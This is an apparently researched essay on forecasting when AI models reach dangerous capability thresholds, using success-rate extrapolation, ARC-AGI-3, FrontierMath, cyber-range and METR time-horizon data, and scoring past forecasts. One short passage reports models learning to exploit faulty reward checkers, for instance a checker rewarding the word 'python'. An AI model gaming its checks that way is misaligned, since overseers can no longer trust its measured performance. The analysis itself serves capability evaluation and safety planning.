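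For the method Khatri and colleagues recommend, B was about 2 in one set of runs, so going from 1% to 10% of the total gain takes 0.23 times C_mid, and going from 10% to 50% takes 0.67 times C_mid. The second stage takes almost three times as long as the first, whereas with the plain gradient in the one-task calculation it took 0.14 times as long. The likely reason is that they averaged over many problems, which smooths out jumps on individual ones. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, where fitting was less stable, so they are weak evidence about very small gains.

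These extrapolations help predict a model's average score later in the same run, but not when it will first solve a particular hard problem. Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluators separate out the problems that strong models never solve, because easier problems hide them in a mixed set.

### What low and zero success rates tell a forecaster

A 1% success rate is a strong sign that a developer could soon train the model to succeed reliably, provided the developer can check attempts automatically, run many of them and give the model many similar tasks to practise on. Breaking into practice networks meets these conditions fairly well, because a program can check whether the model reached a hidden file. Helping a novice grow a pathogen does not, because checking each attempt would require laboratory work. Long attempts can also slow training. At a 1% success rate, 100 successes take about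 10,000 attempts, or 40,000 hours of running time if each attempt lasts four hours.

The checker does not have to be perfect. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training with random checker errors still improves the model if correct attempts are more likely to pass than incorrect ones. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones. At a success rate of 1%, it rewards 11 wrong attempts for every right one, but the theory predicts that these errors will mainly slow learning down. Tests on programming tasks with artificial checker errors supported the condition.

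Systematic errors are worse because the model can learn to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker that wrongly accepted some approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker was passing almost every wrong answer, and training stalled below the best achievable result. Another faulty checker rewarded answers for containing the word "python", and real performance fell to nearly zero.

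Training can also stall even when the reward is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes practical problems with this training, reports on a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its success rate rose at first but levelled off at around step 2,000, below the published result of a smaller model. *What Broke & Why* suggests that the reward gave no guidance on how to search. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, Yang (2026) found that the starting success rate alone does not determine how training affects performance on a task. A 1% success rate is therefore a reason to expect that training can improve the ability, but it doesn't guarantee that the ability will become reliable.

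A measured success rate of zero is weak evidence when it comes from few attempts. Each of Sun and colleagues' 1,000-step training runs included 768,000 attempts. At a true success rate of one in 10,000, such a run would start with about one success every 13 steps, but a test with 128 attempts per task would record no success on nearly 99% of the tasks. The developer may also be able to give partial credit or train on easier tasks of the same kind.

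A model doesn't have to find the first success itself if it can train on solutions from a stronger model or a human expert. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts they tested. A weak model's failures are therefore less reassuring once a stronger model can do the task.

A success rate of zero is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if it persists after a developer has tried to train the ability in. But this requires someone to create the dangerous model deliberately, as does the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues. A short training attempt may also fail to reveal the ability. On the main Manufactoria task, the model's success rate was still below 0.01% after the 100 steps of partial credit. If a developer had stopped there and tested it 128 times on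 each of the 100 test puzzles, it would have produced about one success at most.

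## Success rates of frontier models from 2025 to 2026

The Manufactoria experiments followed one model through training, but outsiders see only the models that companies release. Four series of published scores from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the rise from rare to near-certain success. They come from a set of puzzle games, a mathematics benchmark, a simulated network attack and METR's time horizon. Forecasters who plotted these scores on a log scale would usually have had some warning, but they would often have misjudged how fast success rates would rise.

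### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at least two people completed each game the first time they saw it. The official scores for leading models come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private.

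Games have several levels, which players complete in order. A completed level scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of moves the model made and h is the median number among people who completed the level. A level that the model does not complete scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score and the last for 5/15. The final score is the average over all games, so very different performances can earn similar scores.

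| Performance on games with five levels | Games completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every level, with five times as many moves as people | 100% | 4% |
| Only the first level of each game, with as many moves as people | 0% | 6.7% |
| Every level, with twice as many moves as people | 100% | 25% |
| A quarter of the games, with as many moves as people, and nothing in the others | 25% | 25% |

A model that halves its number of moves can quadruple its score without completing any more levels, so growth on a log scale may exaggerate the growth in successes. This mattered less than ARC Prize had expected. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, leading models that figure out how a game works generally need about as many moves as people do. Their scores are therefore close to a weighted share of levels completed.

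### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The next table lists each new record on the private games. Each forecast extends one of the three growth curves through the two previous records to the date of the new record, treating the score as if it were a success rate.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Exponential | Logistic | Square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | – | – |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – | – | – |
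| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 2% to 3% | 2% to 3% | 2% to 3% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | over 100% | 97% | 85% |

At the start of May, ARC-AGI-3 scores showed no growth to extrapolate. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both new models and both below the March record. ARC Prize also studied 160 of their attempts and found that completing an early level was a poor sign of understanding. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while misunderstanding what a click did. The second level required the correct understanding, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

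On 1 June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 1.5%, a threefold rise and the first sign of growth. Some of the rise may have come from the prompt, which ARC Prize had just rewritten to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models with the new prompt because that would have cost about $40,000.

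The March score has a similar problem. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched the human baseline from the second-best person to the median, allowed credit for beating it by up to 15%, and reissued fifteen games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparing scores from before and after this date mixes changes in the models with changes in the games and the scoring. The table gives the rescored figure, 0.50%. Before the change, the highest score at release was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

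The July forecasts from all three curves were two to four times too low, and the September forecasts were all too high. The errors depend heavily on the choice of points. With the records of 1 June and 24 July, skipping the one between them, the logistic forecast for September would have been 84% and the square-root forecast 63%. The square-root forecast is almost exactly right, but one accurate forecast out of several attempts is weak evidence for that curve.

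The records also alternate between Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two-week gap in July reflects release dates more than the pace of progress. Scores from a single company avoid this problem. A Grok model from xAI scored 0.10% in March. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 0.32% for Grok 4.5 on 16 July, 2.11% for Grok 4.6 on 11 August and 10.05% for Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Extending the curves from the Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scores gives 41% (exponential), 30% (logistic) or 13% (square-root) for September. The square-root curve is again the closest, although the table does not show how ARC Prize ran each test.

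Partial credit started to rise five weeks before the first completed game, so someone who counted only completed games would have had much less warning. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first leading model to complete any game in ARC Prize's tests, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that fifteen days later, Opus 5 completed five of the public games that no model had completed before.

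A change of method may explain the speed of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra, which researchers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize describes similar notation in GPT-6 Astra's notes. This would fit Hu and colleagues' suggestion that success accelerates when a better method overtakes an older one.

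Another possible explanation is that developers trained their models on similar games after ARC-AGI-3 came out. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that something like this happened with earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the right number for each colour, although the prompt did not mention the numbering. The published scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the difference matters for a forecast because targeted practice would raise scores on these games much faster than on a dangerous task that nobody was practising.

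### One model, two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard test and 99.9% in another test on the same private games, reported on the same day. The difference was the *harness*, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

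ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the sixth effort level, between high and maximum, the scores were 59.3% and 98.4%. If ARC Prize had tested Astra only with low effort in the standard harness, the model would have looked much weaker than Opus 5. With the Provider Adapter, it did better with no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level, so an attacker would not save money by using the weaker set-up.

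At maximum effort, the change of harness raised Astra's log-odds by 3.7. This was more than the gain of 3.0 from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in the standard harness, which took eight weeks and a new generation of models. A forecaster who mixed scores from the two harnesses would attribute the harness's effect to the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, made this mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness.

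OpenAI had already found the effect with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

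OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same kind of gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the dispute that followed. ARC Prize argued that the fair way to compare models is to use a standard harness without any company's special settings. That is a good reason to keep the harness fixed when measuring a trend, but estimating what a capable attacker could do with a model also requires testing it with the best available harness.

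Even in March, when official scores were below 1%, a specialised harness could sometimes raise a model's score far higher. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The low official score therefore understated what the model could do on the first game but not on the second. A forecaster could have told the two cases apart only by trying to build a better harness.

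After September, models from several developers scored above 97%. ARC Prize lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The list gives 99.95% for GPT-6, so it probably shows each model's score with its best harness, and these scores do not continue the series that ended at 62.7%.

Smaller models remained far behind on ARC-AGI-3, and their scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, were poor predictors of the gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.44% and 2.55%.

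### FrontierMath

Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4, its hardest group of problems, rose similarly over a longer period. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 and later reached 48%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the news outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

If the rise from 5% to 48% counts as one step, a second equal step would reach 94% on the logistic curve and 84% on the square-root curve. The exponential curve would pass 100% less than a third of the way through that second step. A forecaster who saw the first two scores therefore had good reason to expect that models would soon solve most of the problems, but could not have predicted a date from this calculation, because the time a step takes can change.

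The two scores also come from different sets of problems. The launch score is for an original set of 50, and Astra's is for a set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026 after correcting errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so the original scores may have understated the models' ability, and some of the later gain may have come from the corrections.

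The last scores differ by only a few problems. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.93% in July on the 41 problems of the new set that Epoch AI keeps private. That score equals 34 solved problems, and 97.6% matches 40. The six extra problems raise the log-odds by 2.1, compared with 2.9 for the entire rise from 5% to 48%. Near 100%, a trend in log-odds can depend on a single problem.

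### Partial progress in a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. One model completed 16 steps on average. A later model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of that model finished it in 6 of 10.

An average of 16 steps could mean that the model was close to finishing or that it was stuck. Suppose that the model must complete the steps in order, that it has the same chance q of completing each one, and that the attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

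q + q² + … + q³²

This equals 16 if q is about 95.3%. A model with that q would finish the whole attack in about 21% of attempts and would fail ten attempts in a row about 9% of the time. On the same assumptions, finishing 30% of the time requires a q of 96.3%, and finishing 60% of the time requires 98.4%, so the later successes would have come from modest improvements at each step.

If every attempt had instead stopped at the seventeenth step, the average would also be 16, but the chance of finishing would be zero. A successor that could get past that step might then finish often or get stuck at the next hard one. The average was a useful warning that the model could already complete half of the attack, but a forecaster could not use it to determine which of these situations applied. The share of attempts that reached each step would have been much more informative.

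Results from ten attempts are also imprecise. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two versions were equally good, a split of the nine successes at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The evidence for the step from no complete attacks to some is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the doubling that followed.

The institute also estimates how quickly the length of cyber task that models can complete is growing. It first put the doubling time at 8 months, which means that tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year. It later shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, which means that they become 5.9 times as long. Both forecasts were straight lines on a log scale, and newer models then exceeded both.

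### METR's time horizon

The institute's measure resembles METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. David Rein, one of its developers, describes the method in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR has people with relevant expertise do tasks that take from a few seconds to about ten hours. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, or estimates the length when there are none. The tasks mostly involve software, cybersecurity and machine learning. One of the harder tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints.

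METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

log-odds of success = A − B log₂ T

where T is the length of the task in minutes. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, 2^(A/B). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, A was 4.13 and B was 0.70, which gives a horizon of about 60 minutes. The same curve gives 80% success on tasks of 15 minutes, 10% on tasks of almost nine hours, and 1% on tasks of 94 hours. METR had no tasks anywhere near that long, so the last figure is pure extrapolation.

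In September 2025, Rein said that the time horizon was about two hours and had doubled every seven months over the previous five or six years. At that rate, it would reach 16 hours in June 2027. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that it had doubled faster, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, about fifteen months ahead of the seven-month trend.

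METR changed its tasks between these measurements, so they are not exactly comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes on the old tasks and 5 hours and 20 minutes on the new ones. In March 2026, METR also corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Both changes are small compared with the difference between two hours and sixteen hours.

The measure has a ceiling because METR needs tasks that a model often fails. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range tested. METR therefore describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Even steady improvement above that level could appear as a flat line or erratic jumps.

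A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who know how, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to set expertise aside and measure something closer to the number of actions a task needs. Two tasks of the same length can therefore have very different success rates, so a forecaster still has to test the dangerous task itself.

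### Two models of task length

To turn a growing horizon into a forecast for one task, a forecaster needs to know how success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a constant failure rate. He treats a long task as many short subtasks of equal difficulty, all of which must succeed. For a model with a 50% horizon of h, this gives

p = 2^(−T/h)

Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, proposes a model based on the ratings used for chess players. In his view, longer tasks are harder mainly because they are more likely to contain a very hard subtask. Imagine that the AI model draws n_M random numbers and the task draws n_T from the same range. The AI model succeeds if it has the highest number. Every number has the same chance of being the highest, so

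p = n_M/(n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to the length of the task, the odds of success are h/T.

The two models agree at a 50% success rate but differ greatly on tasks much longer than the horizon. On a task ten times as long, Ord's gives a success rate of 0.1% and Hilton's 9%. They also give very different forecasts for a given task. If h doubles every four months, which is close to METR's estimate for the period since 2023, the forecast times are as follows.

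| Rise in success rate | Constant failure rate (Ord) | Rating model (Hilton) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 4.0 months | 13.8 months |
| 10% to 50% | 6.9 months | 12.7 months |
| 50% to 90% | 10.9 months | 12.7 months |
| 90% to 99% | 13.6 months | 13.8 months |

Ord's model produces the square-root curve, because doubling h halves −ln p, and Hilton's produces the logistic curve. The square-root curve rose more slowly when both had to pass through 1% and 10% on fixed dates. This table instead fixes the growth of the horizon, and the success rate rises faster in Ord's model. Under Ord's model, a developer who first measures a 1% success rate has about 11 months until the rate reaches 50%, compared with more than two years under Hilton's.

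Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than either model would predict at this pace. For the score to rise from 1.5% to 30.16% between 1 June and 24 July, h would have had to double every 29 days in Ord's model and every 11 days in Hilton's. Forecasts based on a general trend in task length can therefore badly underestimate progress on a particular kind of task.

Hilton checked his model against METR's fitted curves. If the odds of success are h/T, the log-odds should fall by 1 whenever the natural logarithm of the task length rises by 1. For the 14 AI models in his table, the fall ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86. He expected values slightly below 1 because errors in the measured task lengths flatten the curve. Taken at face value, a slope of 0.86 would lengthen the first two times in his column to about 16 and 15 months.

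This supports Hilton's model only slightly, because Ord's formula also gives a slope close to 1 on short tasks. The slope in Ord's formula grows with task length, to about 1.4 at the horizon and 2.6 where the success rate is 10%, so an average dominated by easy tasks would hide the difference between the two models. Hilton notes that Ord's model ignores AI models' ability to recover from small errors, and that his own ignores the fact that they sometimes fail on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that he considers the constant failure rate a first approximation and expects a better model to replace it.

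Long tasks would better distinguish Ord's formula from Hilton's. In 100 attempts at tasks ten times as long as a model's horizon, Ord's formula predicts no successes about 91% of the time, while Hilton's predicts about nine successes. METR's ten-hour tasks are long enough to test a model with a one-hour horizon, but testing a model with a 16-hour horizon would require tasks that take people 160 hours, or about four working weeks.

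## Forecasts of threshold crossings compared with outcomes

Since late 2024, several groups have published forecasts with a number and a date, and most can now be scored. Forecasters tended to predict that models would reach high scores on hacking and virology tests later than they did, and they overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. Developers warned of their own threshold declarations one to five months in advance, but they also decide whether to make those declarations.

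### A trend line and a survey on the same benchmarks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how the best models would do on three benchmarks in January 2026. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs to fix, Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches an expert's reference solution.

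Their method has two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the release dates of leading models and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

Here c, d, e and f are numbers to fit, and σ is the same function as in Ho and colleagues' formula. Together, the two steps give a logistic curve with release date on the horizontal axis.

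Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six older benchmarks before choosing this one. Its root mean squared error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. A version that replaced the rating with a measure of general ability, calculated from other benchmarks, had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but leading models often lack the scores it needs. Some backtest periods lasted only two months, while the real forecasts extended almost a year ahead.

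For two of the benchmarks, the researchers made a low forecast, which assumes simple software around the model, and a high forecast, which includes the best published scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, repaired about 33% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple software and 62.2% with the best public software.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that covered the same benchmarks and two others. The 421 respondents answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results.

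| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 54% (low), 87% (high) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% (low), 66% (high) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

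On Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous ability, both forecasts were far too low. The log-odds rose by 2.1 from the score that respondents saw, while the high trend forecast implied a rise of 1.3. Part of the survey's error came from its starting score, because the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI also found that many respondents had expected companies not to publish high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny.

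Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted the forecasts almost entirely to models released before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This may also explain much of the error on RE-Bench, although the final score covers only five of its seven tasks.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate, but it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. This score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards expected more sudden gains, and their median was about ten points too high.

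Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, so the respondents were not badly overconfident. But they were all predicting the same five results, so their forecasts are closer to five tests of their judgment than to several hundred.

### Errors in SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, the high trend forecast and the survey median were too high by six and seven points, respectively. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because other analyses estimated that only 5% to 10% of problems were faulty. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed every problem with such tests, about 82 of the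 benchmark's 500, could score at most 83.6%.

This ceiling is below the forecasts of 87% and 88%, but a model can score above it. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the model failed only about 30 problems and must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the official fixes in its training data. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems. Anthropic argues that such exposure does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement, according to *SWE-bench*, a summary of its analysis. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the company's figures. An error of six or seven points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a forecasting method.

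### Forecasts of dates and later results

Three surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute add forecasts about biology and task length. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial. The third survey, from spring 2026, appears in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The next table lists these forecasts, the dates from Pimpale and colleagues, and a trend forecast from the Forecasting AI Futures blog post *AI and Biological Risk*.

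| Forecaster | When | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | When will a model score 90% on SWE-bench Verified? | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | When will a model score 90% on Cybench? | December 2026 | Probably February 2026 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | When will a model score 1 on RE-Bench? | December 2026 | By the end of 2025, on five of seven tasks |
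| Biology panel | Before April 2025 | When will a model match the best of five teams of virologists on a test? | After 2030 (most participants) | April 2025 |
| Respondents of Parry and colleagues | Second half of 2025 | What share of novices with language models will complete three laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |
| Forecasting AI Futures | Second half of 2025 | When will the 50% time horizon reach 8 hours? | April 2026 | At least 16 hours in March 2026 |
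| 2026 panel, experts | April to May 2026 | What will the longest 80% time horizon be by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The predicted date for SWE-bench Verified was nearly right, but the score did not follow the predicted curve. The best Claude models scored 80.9% in November 2025 and 80.8% in February 2026, and two months later Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. In log-odds, this last rise was slightly larger than the rise from 55% to 80.9% that the survey had covered. A commenter in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* calls it a discontinuous jump. The commenter had tried to convert the scores into time horizons but didn't publish the result, because scores on the benchmark seemed to level off at an unknown ceiling well below 100%.

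The forecast for reaching 90% on Cybench had a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029, but models probably crossed that threshold before the interval began. Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved those 35 in every attempt. It would have needed to solve one of the other five to reach 90% on the full set. The RE-Bench interval contained the crossing, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

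These dates also depended on elicitation. With simple software, the forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, almost two years later than with the best software. Safeguards planned around the later date would have come much too late.

The virology forecasts missed by much more. Most participants expected it to take at least five more years for a model to match the best team on a test of fixing problems with laboratory procedures, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. It answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the best team.

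The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implied fairly slow growth. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so reaching 3.4 hours would take one doubling about every seven months, which is METR's older, slower trend. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, METR's rate for the period since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, already above the general public's median forecast of 3 hours and close to the superforecasters' 3.5.

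The blog Forecasting AI Futures assumed a faster trend, a doubling every four months, and still seems to have underestimated growth. But much of the error came from a change in how METR measured time horizons. The blog started from a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Using its revised tasks of January 2026, METR estimated 3 hours and 34 minutes for the same model. Two doublings from there would give about 14 hours, much closer to the later result.

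### Forecasts that were too high or too early

Forecasts were most clearly too high for practical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus in cells. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. Of the group without language models, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with them.

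| Respondents | Forecast with internet only | Forecast with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |

The results correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit from the models. But the 95% interval for the group with language models is roughly 1% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' median was too high. After learning the result, the respondents predicted 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

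Experts expected the result on the written test years later than it happened, and their forecasts for practical work in the same field were several times too high. The trial found no sign that novices with o3 had expert help, which is what someone would have concluded a few months earlier, in April 2025, by treating the virology test as a measure of laboratory skill.

Some people who expect rapid progress also overestimated scores in the 2025 survey. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, one of its staff, overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen overestimated them on RE-Bench. Epoch AI's review reports that its writer had thought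 75% a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath, almost twice the eventual score.

According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed back their predicted dates for human-level AI during 2025 and moved them earlier again in 2026.

### Developers' warnings about their own models

Developers can test models that outsiders have not seen, so their warnings should be better informed than forecasts based on public trends. The next table shows how many days before the declaration each warning came. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic applies to models that may substantially help novices make biological or similar weapons.

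| Developer and danger | Warning | Declaration | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | 25 February 2025: models are "on the cusp" of helping novices | 17 July 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | 142 days |
| OpenAI, biology | 18 June 2025: forthcoming models should reach High | 17 July 2025: the same declaration | 29 days |
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | 24 February 2025: the next model may well need ASL-3 safeguards | 22 May 2025: Anthropic applies them to Claude Opus 4 | 87 days |
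| OpenAI, hacking | 7 August 2026: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 1 September 2026: OpenAI names Astra its first Critical model | 25 days |

OpenAI's first biology warning, in the system card (the published test report) for its Deep Research tool, gave no date beyond "the near future". In April 2025, the company replaced its framework with a new version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The next day, it released o3 and o4-mini and judged both below High. Its June warning was more specific. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described additional safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that executives expected forthcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors" of o3, according to SiliconANGLE's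 *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025).

By its June statement, OpenAI may already have been testing the model it declared High a month later, which would make the statement closer to an early announcement than a forecast. The February warning is better evidence of foresight because it came before two models that did not reach the level.

OpenAI's biology declaration was a precaution. The company did not claim to have shown that ChatGPT agent could help a novice, and when it released GPT-5 in August, it again said that it lacked definitive evidence of this. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 was also precautionary. The company could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. In its trial of weapons planning, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and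 the risk limit was five times. Forecasting AI Futures points out that the group without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would mean 125%, which makes the scale unclear. Both declarations show that the developers could no longer rule out the danger, so their dates cannot be used as the dates when a model proved dangerous.

On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI classified as High for hacking, again as a precaution. That was 208 days before the company named Astra its first Critical model. Starting to prepare for Critical in February would have given someone almost seven months, compared with less than four weeks if they waited for the explicit warning in August. OpenAI began giving selected organisations access to Astra two days after declaring it Critical in September.

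Outsiders gave the biology declaration low odds. The median respondent in the 2025 survey put the chance that OpenAI would report a High model by the end of the year at 30%. On 8 July 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's public warning and nine days before the declaration, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) was 40%, based on only nine forecasters.

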